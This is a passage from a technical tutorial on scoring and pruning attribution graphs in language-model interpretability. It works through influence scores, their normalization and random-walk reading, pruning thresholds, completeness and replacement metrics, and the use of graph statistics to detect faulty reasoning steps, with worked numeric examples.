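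Ge and colleagues add up all the paths among the nodes they keep, so a surviving feature's total counts both its positive and its negative paths. With $\tau = 1.5$, $p$ would stay in the example with its correct total of 2. But $\tau$ is positive, so any node with a negative total effect falls below it, however large the effect. Removing such a node raises the target, so a circuit without its suppressing features can produce a higher logit than the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues base their pruning on the absolute values of the edges and describe it as more global than either of these methods.

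## Absolute values, normalization and the influence score

The signed total effect measures how far a logit would move if we removed a feature, but it is less useful for choosing which of several thousand nodes to look at. Strong suppressors rank at the bottom, and a feature with two large opposing paths looks unimportant. Since some totals are negative, it also makes little sense to say that a set of nodes accounts for 80% of their sum. Ameisen and colleagues instead rank nodes by an influence score, which sums over the same paths but takes the absolute value of each edge and measures it relative to the other inputs of the same target.

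### How to build the score

The calculation starts from the matrix of edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source. We take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values in its row:

$$\hat A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}.$$

The result is the normalized adjacency matrix. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and every row that contains an edge sums to 1. Embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges, so their rows contain only zeros. The published pseudocode divides by at least $10^{-8}$, so these rows stay at zero instead of becoming undefined.

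Normalization also removes each feature's arbitrary scale, because rescaling a feature multiplies all its incoming edges by the same factor. We can therefore multiply normalized edges along a path directly, which we can't do with raw edges.

The next step adds up all the paths:

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

Like the series for the signed weights, this one stops after finitely many terms. $B_{ts}$ is the sum over all paths from $s$ to $t$ of the product of the normalized edge weights along each path. Subtracting $I$ removes only the paths of length zero.

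The pseudocode's name for $B$, "indirect influence matrix", is misleading because the first term of $B$ is $\hat A$, which contains the direct edges. A feature whose only path to the logit is a single direct edge still has a positive score. The purely indirect part is $B - \hat A$.

The last step reduces $B$ to one number per node. Ameisen and colleagues take the rows that belong to output nodes and weight each by the probability $\pi_y$ that the model gives to that token:

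$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_y \pi_y\, B_{ys}.$$

When the rows of $B$ are targets, the probabilities have to multiply $B$ from the left, but the pseudocode puts the column of probabilities on the right. That product uses the columns of the output nodes, which are all zero because output nodes have no outgoing edges, so code that follows the pseudocode would give every node a score of zero.

### A random walk back from the logit

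Since the entries in each non-empty row of $\hat A$ are positive and sum to one, we can read them as the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at an output node and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, each with probability equal to its normalized edge weight. It ends when it reaches an embedding or error node.

The probability of following a path is the product of the normalized edges along it. Adding up these probabilities over all paths between $s$ and $t$ gives $B_{ts}$, the expected number of times that a walk from $t$ visits $s$. In a graph without cycles, a walk can visit a node at most once, so $B_{ts}$ is also the probability that the walk passes through $s$, and it lies between 0 and 1.

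If each active feature has at least one incoming edge, every walk ends at an embedding or an error node, so the scores of these nodes for a single output node add up to exactly 1. The feature scores add up to the average number of features that a walk visits, which can be as high as 17 in the 18-layer model. Within one layer, they add up to at most 1, because a walk can visit at most one feature per layer.

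In the four-node example, feature $p$ receives an edge only from $e$. Feature $q$ receives 1 from $e$ and 2 from $p$, and the logit $y$ receives 1, −2 and 6 from $e$, $p$ and $q$. The absolute values of the edges into $y$ add up to 9. With the nodes in the order $e, p, q, y$, the two matrices are

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\\tfrac13&\tfrac23&0&0\\\tfrac19&\tfrac29&\tfrac23&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&\tfrac23&0&0\\1&\tfrac23&\tfrac23&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

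A walk from $y$ steps to $q$ with probability 2/3, so $q$ scores 0.667. It reaches $p$ directly with probability 2/9 and through $q$ with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so $p$ also scores 6/9 = 0.667. But the signed total effect of $q$ is +6, while that of $p$ is +2. The embedding scores 1 because every walk ends there.

The two feature scores add up to 1.333, the average number of features on a walk. This sum overstates the pair's joint influence because it counts walks through both features twice. Only walks that step straight from $y$ to $e$ miss both features, so the chance of visiting at least one is 8/9, or 0.889.

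Suppose the graph has a second output node $z$, with edges of 3 from $p$ and −1 from $q$. Its logit is 2 and its token has probability 0.046, compared with 5 and 0.93 for $y$. A walk from $z$ visits $p$ with probability 0.75 + (0.25 × 2/3) = 0.917 and $q$ with probability 0.25. Weighted by the token probabilities, the influence is 0.66 for $p$, 0.63 for $q$ and 0.976 for $e$. The embedding no longer scores 1 because the two token probabilities sum to only 0.976 and the pseudocode doesn't rescale them. Dividing every score by 0.976 would return the embedding's score to 1 without changing the ranking.

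Positive scores also make an unfinished graph usable. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compute incoming edges only for the most influential nodes found so far. They treat every unexplored node as an error node, so a walk ends at the first one it reaches. Exploring that node adds new paths and removes none, so scores can only rise as the graph grows. A signed total could also fall, since a new path may be large and negative.

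### When influence equals the signed share

There is a case in which the influence score and the signed total effect agree exactly. Suppose that $t$ and all the features upstream of it receive only positive edges, and that none of them has a constant $\beta$. The absolute values then add up to the same number as the edges themselves, which is the node's value $a_t$. So

$$\hat A_{ts} = \frac{A_{s\to t}}{a_t} = P_{ts},$$

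where $P$ is the matrix of signed shares. The two matrices are identical in this part of the graph, and so are the sums over their paths. Because $T_{s\to t} = a_t\,[(I-P)^{-1}]_{ts}$, for any source $s$ other than $t$ itself

$$B_{ts} = \frac{T_{s\to t}}{a_t}.$$

Under these conditions, a score of 0.3 means that removing the source would lower the target by 30%, provided the active features stay active.

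In general, the two matrices differ by a factor that depends only on the target:

$$\hat A_{ts} = c_t\,|P_{ts}|, \qquad c_t = \frac{|a_t|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}.$$

Without constants, $c_t$ is 1 if all the inputs to $t$ have the same sign, and it shrinks towards 0 as positive and negative inputs cancel. A path's contribution to the influence score is the absolute value of its signed share, multiplied by the $c$ of every node on the path after the source. In the example, $c_p$ and $c_q$ are 1, and $c_y$ is 5/9. The direct edge from $p$ has a signed share of −0.4 in the logit, so its contribution is 0.4 × 5/9 = 2/9, as in the matrix above.

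Constants change $c_t$ even when every edge is positive. Suppose a feature's edges add up to 3, and one of them is 1.5. That edge normalizes to 0.5 whatever the constant is. If the constant is −1, the activation is 2 and the edge's signed share is 0.75. If the constant is +1, the activation is 4 and the share is 0.375. Influence is therefore lower than the signed share when the constant is negative and higher when it is positive.

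Taking absolute values discards the sign of each effect. If the edge from $q$ to $y$ were −6 instead of 6, both features would have a signed total effect of −6 on the logit, and removing either would raise it, but their influence scores would still be 0.667.

Taking absolute values also hides cancellation between paths. If the direct edge from $p$ to $y$ were −4 instead of −2, it would exactly offset the +4 that $p$ contributes through $q$, and removing $p$ would leave the logit unchanged. The absolute values of the edges into $y$ would then add up to 11, so $p$ would score 4/11 + (6/11 × 2/3) = 0.727 and $q$ only 6/11 = 0.545, even though $p$ has no total effect. The score is still useful for seeing the mechanism, since it counts both of $p$'s paths, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what removing $p$ would do.

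The score also discards how strongly a target fired relative to the size of its inputs. Suppose the barely active feature, with inputs of 2.00 and −1.99, adds its activation of 0.01 to a logit that gets another 1.00 directly from an embedding. Removing the suppressing input would raise the feature's activation to 2.00 and the logit from 1.01 to 3.00, so the suppressor's signed total effect is −1.99, almost twice the size of the original logit. But a walk from the logit reaches the feature only about 1% of the time and then moves to the suppressor about half the time, so the suppressor's influence is about 0.005. Its influence is small because the score measures a node's part in the signal that reached the output, and the suppressor mainly kept signal from reaching it.

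Finally, influence scores are proportions, so multiplying every edge into $y$ by 100 would not change any score for $y$. A feature that supplies half of the input to a logit gets the same score for that logit whether the inputs are large or small. When we combine scores across several logits, we weight the logits only by their token probabilities.

### Other ways to normalize

The most obvious way to keep the signs is to divide each edge by the signed sum of its row. Without constants, that sum is $a_t$ and the result is the matrix of signed shares. This matrix gives correct total effects even when inputs nearly cancel.

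With constants, the signed sum of a feature's edges no longer equals its activation, so dividing by that sum gives the wrong shares. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1.2, with 1.5 coming from constants and −0.3 from its edges. An input of 0.3 supplies a quarter of the activation, but dividing it by the signed sum gives −1, which has the wrong sign and is four times too large in magnitude. If the edges summed to −0.003, the result would be −100. To get signed shares, we should divide by the activation and include the constant.

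The pseudocode's lower limit of $10^{-8}$ on row sums is harmless when all the edges are positive. But if we delete the line that takes absolute values and keep the limit, any row with a negative sum gets divided by $10^{-8}$, which multiplies its edges by 100 million.

A second option is to clamp negative edges to zero before normalizing. In the example, the edges into $y$ become 1, 0 and 6. Feature $q$ then scores 6/7 = 0.857 and $p$ scores 6/7 × 2/3 = 0.571. The score now counts only paths whose edges are all positive, so it is easier to interpret as support for the output. A feature whose only path to the logit is a negative edge scores zero. A feature that acts only by suppressing a suppressor also scores zero, because both edges of its path are negative, even though its total effect on the output is positive.

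Clamping can also exaggerate weak inputs. If a logit receives 0.1 from one feature and −5 from another, the first feature gets a score of 1. If a node receives only negative edges, clamping sets its whole row to zero, and walks that reach it stop there. The scores of the embeddings and error nodes then add up to less than 1. Taking absolute values avoids both problems.

The result also depends on whether edges are merged before or after taking absolute values. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) trace circuits in diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps. Their target is the preactivation of a single feature, and they rank nodes by the summed strength of all paths to it. An image in their main experiments has 1,024 positions, so they first merge all copies of a feature at different positions into one node by adding their signed edges.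 This reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 12 for targets in the image stream. But if a feature contributes 3 at one position and −3 at another, the merged edge is zero, and taking absolute values afterward cannot recover the two contributions. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that merging can hide such cancellations. To avoid missing a source altogether, they use edge magnitudes to choose which nodes to explore before merging the positions.

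They also keep the transcoder's decoder biases out of the edges, so that error nodes contain only what the transcoder failed to capture, and note that adding the biases to the error nodes would be mathematically equivalent. The two choices are equivalent for the signed sum, but not for a normalized score. Suppose a target receives 3 from features and 1 from an error node, while a decoder bias contributes −1. If the bias stays separate, the error node gets a quarter of the target's influence. If we add the bias to the error node, its edge becomes zero and the features get all of the influence.

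In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use path sums to edit facts stored in a language model. They look for the features responsible for an old answer, such as the name of a former president, and change those features' decoder vectors to produce a new one. Their formula for the total attribution matrix is the same as the one for $B$, but they apply it to raw, signed edges and normalize only the resulting totals. They cite the chain rule to justify multiplying edges along a path, but the chain rule multiplies derivatives, and their edges also include activations.

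In the four-node example, this method gives totals of 47 for $e$, 10 for $p$ and 6 for $q$. Normalizing them afterwards gives 0.75, 0.16 and 0.10, which ranks $p$ ahead of $q$, although $q$'s signed total effect is three times $p$'s. After 1,000 edits, Liu and colleagues' method did better than six alternatives on almost every measure. This result shows that the features the method finds are good enough for editing, but it doesn't test the path sum on its own, because the method optimizes the features' decoder vectors after selecting them.

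| Quantity for the logit $y$ | $e$ | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| Signed total effect | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Signed total effect as a share of the logit | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Influence, absolute values | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Influence, negative edges clamped | 1 | 0.571 | 0.857 |
| Sum of raw edge products | 47 | 10 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues state their formula on the condition that the norm of the edge matrix, a measure of its size, is below one. An attribution graph has no loops and doesn't need this condition, and even the normalized matrix can fail it: if we measure a matrix by its largest row sum, $\hat A$ has a norm of exactly one. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues themselves point out that the edge matrix is nilpotent, which means that some power of it is zero. They compute the sum by repeating

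$$B_k = A\,B_{k-1} + A, \qquad B_1 = A,$$

where $A$ is their matrix of edges. The result is exact once $k$ reaches the length of the longest path. The same procedure works with $\hat A$ and avoids computing an inverse.

### Relevance propagation and attention rollout

Passing credit backwards from an output is an older idea. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a quantity to explain and splits it among the inputs that produced it, then splits each of those amounts in turn. In the notation of Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a node $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes an amount $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ to each input $i$, and

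$$R_j = \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The first equation means that splitting relevance leaves its total unchanged, and the second adds up the relevance a node receives from every node it feeds into.

An attribution graph without constants fits this scheme if each node splits its relevance according to the signed shares, so that $R_{s\leftarrow t} = P_{ts}R_t$. If we start with $R_y = a_y$, the relevance of every other node is its signed total effect on $y$. If we start with $R_y = 1$ and replace $P$ with $\hat A$, each node's relevance is its influence score. The scores of the embeddings and error nodes then sum to 1 because relevance is conserved.

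Designers of LRP rules also have to deal with small denominators. One common rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and another passes relevance only through positive contributions, as clamping does. Tan and colleagues use AttnLRP, a variant for transformers that trades strict conservation for attributions that better match the model's behaviour. Each node in their graphs is the model's hidden state at one layer and token position, so the method needs no transcoders and can handle much longer inputs, including a benchmark of agent tasks averaging more than 12,000 tokens per case. The nodes are harder to interpret than features because they are whole vectors.

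Tan and colleagues also choose a different target, the difference between the logits of a wrong token and the correct one, because they want to know why a model preferred the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Hanna and colleagues' library supports this too, since it can attribute from any function of the logits. The probability-weighted influence score doesn't contrast tokens this way, so a feature's effects on two competing tokens count separately toward a high ranking.

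In the example with two output nodes, feature $p$ raises $y$ by 2 and $z$ by 3 − 0.67 = 2.33, so it slightly favours the less likely token, yet it has the higher influence of the two features. Choosing the difference $y - z$ as the target correctly gives $p$ a signed total effect of −0.33. This total is the sum of −5 along the direct edge and +4.67 through $q$. The influence score again adds the absolute values, so $p$ has an influence of 0.744 on the difference, compared with 0.538 for $q$. A contrastive target removes effects that the two tokens share, but we can see cancellation between paths only if we keep the signs.

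Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, is more closely related to the random walk. It averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer, mixes in the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Attention weights are never negative, and those of each position add up to one, so the product gives the probability that a walk from an output position ends at each input position. The main difference is that attention weights measure how much a head takes from a position, but not whether that information helps or hurts the output, while the edges of an attribution graph measure actual contributions through attention and MLP features. The influence score drops the signs of these contributions only afterwards. Rollout also leaves out the MLPs entirely.

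### A score that some papers call signed

"Influence" isn't always clearly defined. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to related prompts, then tests the groups by intervention. Its glossary defines influence as a feature's "(signed)" contribution to the target logit through linearized paths, calculated with the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, but that procedure doesn't produce a signed node score. Ameisen and colleagues describe influence as unsigned, and take the absolute value of a measured effect before comparing it with influence.

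Birardi and Paulo also appear to use the unsigned version of the score. They take their graphs and node scores from Neuronpedia. An earlier blog post about the method, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, traces these graphs to Anthropic's open-source circuit tracing library, and Hanna and colleagues say that their library prunes with Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm. To select features, Birardi and Paulo rank them by influence and add up the absolute values until the total reaches 95%. Taking absolute values would not change scores that are already positive.

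Whether the ranking is signed affects how we should read one of the control experiments. This control tests whether the groups of features matter by trying to steer the model towards a new answer by amplifying the features with the highest influence on that answer. A signed ranking would put the features that raise the answer's logit first, but an unsigned ranking can put strong suppressors of the answer among them, and amplifying a suppressor works against the intended change.

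## Pruning and scoring a graph with influence

Researchers use influence scores to decide which nodes and edges of an attribution graph to keep, and to measure how much of the model's computation the graph explains through features instead of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues first prune nodes, then prune the edges between the remaining nodes.

### Scoring every node without an inverse

Both steps need each node's influence on the outputs, $\pi^{T}B$, where $\pi$ is a column vector with the token probabilities at the output nodes and zeros elsewhere. The published pseudocode computes $B\pi$ instead in both its node-pruning and edge-pruning functions. Anyone who copies it needs to swap the factors or transpose $B$.

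We can get the same scores without computing $B$, by starting from the outputs and stepping back one edge at a time:

$$v_1 = \pi^{T}\hat A, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k\hat A, \qquad \text{influence} = v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + \cdots$$

Each $v_k$ holds the probability that the random walk is at each node after $k$ steps. In the four-node example, with the logit $y$ given probability 1, the walk is over after three steps.

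| Steps back from $y$ | $e$ | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (influence) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Inverting a matrix for $N$ nodes takes on the order of $N^3$ multiplications. One vector–matrix product takes $N^2$, and we need at most as many products as there are edges in the longest path. For 10,000 nodes and paths of up to 18 edges, the products take at most 1.8 billion multiplications, while inversion takes about a trillion. Inversion also requires storing a second matrix of 100 million entries.

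### Keeping the strongest nodes and edges

To prune nodes, Ameisen and colleagues sort them by influence and keep the highest-scoring ones until their scores add up to 80% of the total. In the example with two output nodes, the scores are 0.976 for $e$, 0.66 for $p$ and 0.63 for $q$. The first two add up to 72% of the total, and $q$ brings it to 100%. The pseudocode keeps a node only if the running total including that node is at or below the threshold, so it would drop $q$, the feature with the largest signed total effect on the more likely token. In a graph with thousands of nodes, dropping one node at the boundary hardly matters.

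Two other details of the pseudocode matter more. Its marks for which nodes to keep are listed in order of influence, so we have to put them back in the graph's own node order. Output nodes have an influence of zero, so they rank last and would be deleted unless we exempt them.

The 80% is a share of the average number of nodes a walk visits after leaving the output, not a share of the output itself. If that average is 2.3, the discarded 20% has a summed score of 0.46, so up to 46% of walks could pass through a discarded node. The percentage is lower if many of the discarded nodes lie on the same walks. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds give the percentage of influence lost only "very roughly speaking."

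Before pruning edges, the algorithm normalizes the surviving graph again, so that each target's remaining inputs sum to one, and recalculates the node scores. It then gives each edge the score

$$\text{score}(s\to t) = \hat A_{ts}\cdot \text{score}(t),$$

which is the probability that a walk reaches $t$ and then steps to $s$. The edges with the highest scores stay until they account for 98% of the sum.

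This formula also needs a score for the output nodes. Their influence is zero, so if the formula used it as their score, every edge into a logit would score zero and the algorithm would cut the outputs off from the rest of the graph. The pseudocode therefore sets each output node's score to its token probability, which is the right value because a walk starts at that node with that probability.

If we keep all four nodes of the example, the edges score as follows.

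| Edge | Normalized weight | Score of target | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| q → y | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 |
| e → p | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| p → q | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| p → y | 0.222 | 1 | 0.222 |
| e → q | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| e → y | 0.111 | 1 | 0.111 |

The scores add up to 2.33, and the direct edge from $e$ to $y$ supplies 4.8% of that. A threshold of 98% keeps all six edges, while one of 95% removes this edge. The library of Hanna and colleagues defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, but the worked example in their paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95. Ameisen and colleagues set their thresholds by hand to get readable graphs without losing the important paths, and they call their choice arbitrary.

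With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. If edges were spread evenly, removing the nodes alone would leave about a hundredth of the edges, and the second step, edge pruning, would remove roughly four fifths of those. The pruned graph is still large, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The second normalization hides what the first step removed. If we delete $p$ from the example, the remaining inputs to $y$ are 1 and 6, which become 1/7 and 6/7, and the influence of $q$ rises from 0.667 to 0.857. The new graph doesn't show that $q$ has lost two thirds of its own input. To judge what a pruned graph still explains, we therefore need scores that account for the removed input.

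### Growing the graph from the output

Building the full graph for a long prompt is wasteful, since most of it will be discarded. Each target node needs its own backward pass, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of active features, and the matrix of edges grows with the square of that number. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by building partial graphs, in which unexplored nodes count as errors. The search starts with the edges into the output nodes, then adds the edges into the few most influential features found so far, updates the ranking, and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes.

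Updating the ranking matters because early scores can be far too low. In the four-node example, the edges into $y$ give $q$ a provisional score of 0.667 and $p$ a score of 0.222. Exploring $q$ adds the walks from $p$ through $q$ to $y$, which triples the score of $p$ to 0.667. A feature that acts mostly through other features can rank high only after the search has explored those features. If we explored a large batch at once, we would choose it partly based on outdated scores.

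Hanna and Ameisen stop after the 7,500 most influential features. They argue that the others are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs fit poorly in memory. The library has the same default limit. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder has 235 active features per token, and at that rate a prompt would reach the limit after about 32 tokens, so most realistic prompts need a partial graph. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which traces circuits behind the memory of AI agents, keeps 4,096 features and then prunes to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

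### Path length

A graph is easier to follow if the chains from prompt to output are short. Ameisen and colleagues measure this by adding up the influence of all paths with at most $\ell$ edges from the embeddings to an output $y$:

$$P_\ell = \sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\ell}\hat A^{\,i}\Big]_{ye}.$$

The difference $P_\ell - P_{\ell-1}$ is the influence of paths with exactly $\ell$ edges. Dividing these differences by the total influence of the embeddings turns them into weights, and the mean path length is the weighted average of $\ell$. In the four-node example, the weights are 1/9 for one edge, 4/9 for two and 4/9 for three (the $e$ column of the first table above), so the mean is 21/9, or 2.33.

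On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had an average path length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 for the graph from per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. One important reason is that cross-layer transcoders merge chains of similar features, as in the Copenhagen example.

### Completeness and replacement

Error nodes are where an explanation runs out, so the obvious question about a graph is how much of its influence comes from them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this. The replacement score is the share of walks from the output that end at a token embedding instead of an error node. If $I(n)$ is the influence of node $n$,

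$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} I(e)}{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} I(e) + \sum_{\text{errors}} I(r)}.$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines this score as the fraction of paths from embeddings to logits that run entirely through features. Taken literally, that fraction is always one, because error nodes have no incoming edges and cannot lie on a path that starts at an embedding. The denominator must also include the paths that start at error nodes, as it does in the procedure of Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025).

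The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, we take the share of its normalized incoming edges that do not come from error nodes, and then average these shares over all such nodes, weighted by influence. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, describe it in this way. In symbols,

$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. The weight $w_t$ is the influence of a feature or, as in edge pruning, the probability of an output token. Embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so they have to stay out of the average. Code that computes one minus the error share for every row would count them as fully explained and inflate the score.

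Both scores equal 1 in the four-node example, which has no error nodes. To score a pruned graph, Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each removed node to the error node at the same layer and token position. If we remove $p$, an error node supplies two thirds of the input to $q$ and 2/9 of the input to $y$. A walk reaches the embedding with probability 1/9 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/3, so the replacement score falls to 0.33. The completeness score falls to 0.60, the weighted average of 7/9 for $y$ (weight 1) and 1/3 for $q$ (weight 2/3).

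If we remove $q$ instead, replacement also falls to 0.33, because both features have an influence of 0.667. But completeness falls further, to 0.45, since two thirds of the logit's own input now comes from an error node.

The two scores are tied together by the length of the walks. At each node, the walk ends in an error with probability $\varepsilon_t$, so the chance that it ever does so is $1-R = \sum_t w_t\varepsilon_t$. The sum of the weights is the average number of steps in a walk, $L$, if we scale the token probabilities to add up to one. Therefore

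$$1-C = \frac{1-R}{L}.$$

Completeness measures the error per step, whereas replacement measures the error accumulated over the whole walk.

This relation explains a comparison that Ameisen and colleagues give for a single prompt.

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness, so at each step they lose a similar share of influence to errors, 20% in the cross-layer graph and 22% in the per-layer graph. But by the formula, an average walk has about 2.0 steps in the cross-layer graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph, and the extra step is another point where the walk can end in an error. On this prompt, then, the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes mainly from its shorter paths and only slightly from better reconstruction.

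Averages over many prompts also favour cross-layer transcoders. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. Lindsey and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 with 260 prompts and found that cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores, even when the number of parameters was the same. They describe the per-layer results as worse, but not dramatically so.

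Zhuo and colleagues report averages for four cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base. The transcoders are the same size but differ in the rule that determines which features are active. All four were scored on the same 100 prompts.

| How the transcoder chooses active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
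| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Strongest across all layers, per token | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last row is Zhuo and colleagues' proposed method. It lets the transcoder use more features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. It scores best on both measures, though the differences in completeness are very small. The JumpReLU transcoder has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features.

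More active features usually make it easier to score well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because the neurons reproduce the MLP exactly. Such a graph is very hard to interpret, so a replacement score is informative only alongside the number of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, the published Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than MLPs reduced to their strongest neurons, while transcoders with a fixed number of active features did not.

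Matching the model's output more closely also doesn't guarantee a better replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further, so that a model running on them alone would predict the same tokens as the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What pruning costs

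If we count removed nodes as errors, we can see how much of the explanation is lost at each threshold. Ameisen and colleagues publish graphs for one acronym prompt at four settings.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 0.12, while the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. A reader who wants the main mechanism can start with a few dozen nodes. But at the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the nodes in this graph comes from errors or pruned nodes, so an input's absence from a pruned graph is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

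Lindsey and colleagues merge removed nodes into error nodes by adding the outputs before taking absolute values, which can also distort the scores. If a removed feature and the error node had opposite effects on a target, those effects cancel, and the graph can look more complete than before.

You can get a small graph by training a transcoder with very few active features, or by training one with more and pruning harder. Lindsey and colleagues tried combinations of the two on GPT-2 and found that, for a given final size, neither extreme had the best replacement score. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, then pruning the rest.

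### Edges between groups of features

Even 55 nodes can contain many near-duplicates. In the acronym example with "Digital", three features respond to that word in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Analysts combine such nodes into a supernode and need a single edge weight between each pair of supernodes. For a source group $G$ and a target group $H$, Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average, which we can write as

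$$\text{edge}(G\to H) = \frac{1}{X}\sum_{t\in H} x_t\Big(\sum_{s\in G}\hat A_{ts}\Big), \qquad X = \sum_{t\in H} x_t.$$

We take the edges to be normalized, and $x_t$ to be the share of target node $t$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. The inner sum is the total input that one target node receives from the source group. The rest of the formula averages these sums over the target group, giving more weight to nodes that get a larger share of their input from outside the group.

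Suppose we group $p$ and $q$ in the four-node example. Feature $p$ receives all its input from $e$, so its external share is 1. Feature $q$ receives a third from $e$ and two thirds from $p$, so its external share is 1/3. The edge from $e$ to the group is

$$\frac{1\times 1 + \tfrac13\times\tfrac13}{1+\tfrac13} = 0.83.$$

A plain average would give 0.67. The weighting reduces the effect of features that mostly repeat a signal from other members of the group, which would otherwise make every outside source look weak. It doesn't remove this effect completely, since the edge is 0.83 rather than 1 even though all the outside input to this group comes from $e$. The remaining 0.17 is the formula's value for an edge from the group to itself.

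In the other direction, the edge from the group to $y$ is 2/9 + 6/9 = 0.89. This sum doesn't show that $p$ lowers the logit directly while $q$ raises it. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes, and $p$ and $q$ fail the second condition. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried, such as clustering features by their decoder vectors or by their edges, covered all the cases they needed.

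Researchers can also calculate completeness and replacement for a graph of supernodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does this by counting a feature as explained only if it belongs to a supernode. Its cutoff at 95% of cumulative influence typically reduces the number of features from 600–5,000 to 200–700. Ameisen and colleagues choose not to score their simplified diagrams because these often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that detect a maths problem. A low score would therefore not mean that the diagram had missed the mechanism.

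### Detecting faulty reasoning from a graph's statistics

All these quantities describe a single graph, but they can also be used to compare graphs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether these quantities can be used to detect mistakes in a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. They built an attribution graph for each step and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was correct.

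The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replaced every MLP with a per-layer transcoder. The model worked through Boolean expressions, multi-step arithmetic, and school maths word problems from GSM8K. A program checked each step for the first two sets. For GSM8K, a larger language model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand.

Zhao and colleagues pruned each graph to keep about 80% of its influence, then reduced it to a fixed list of numbers. The list includes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the influence scores and of the activations, the number of features left after pruning, and how they are spread across the layers. It also includes measures of the graph's shape, such as its density and how central its main nodes are, and the probability and entropy of the model's output. The influence statistics are meant to distinguish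 a computation with a few decisive features from one with many weak ones. The classifier combines many small decision trees.

They compared it with five other methods that use only the output probabilities and five that use the model's internal activations. The measure below, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

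| Problems | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% |

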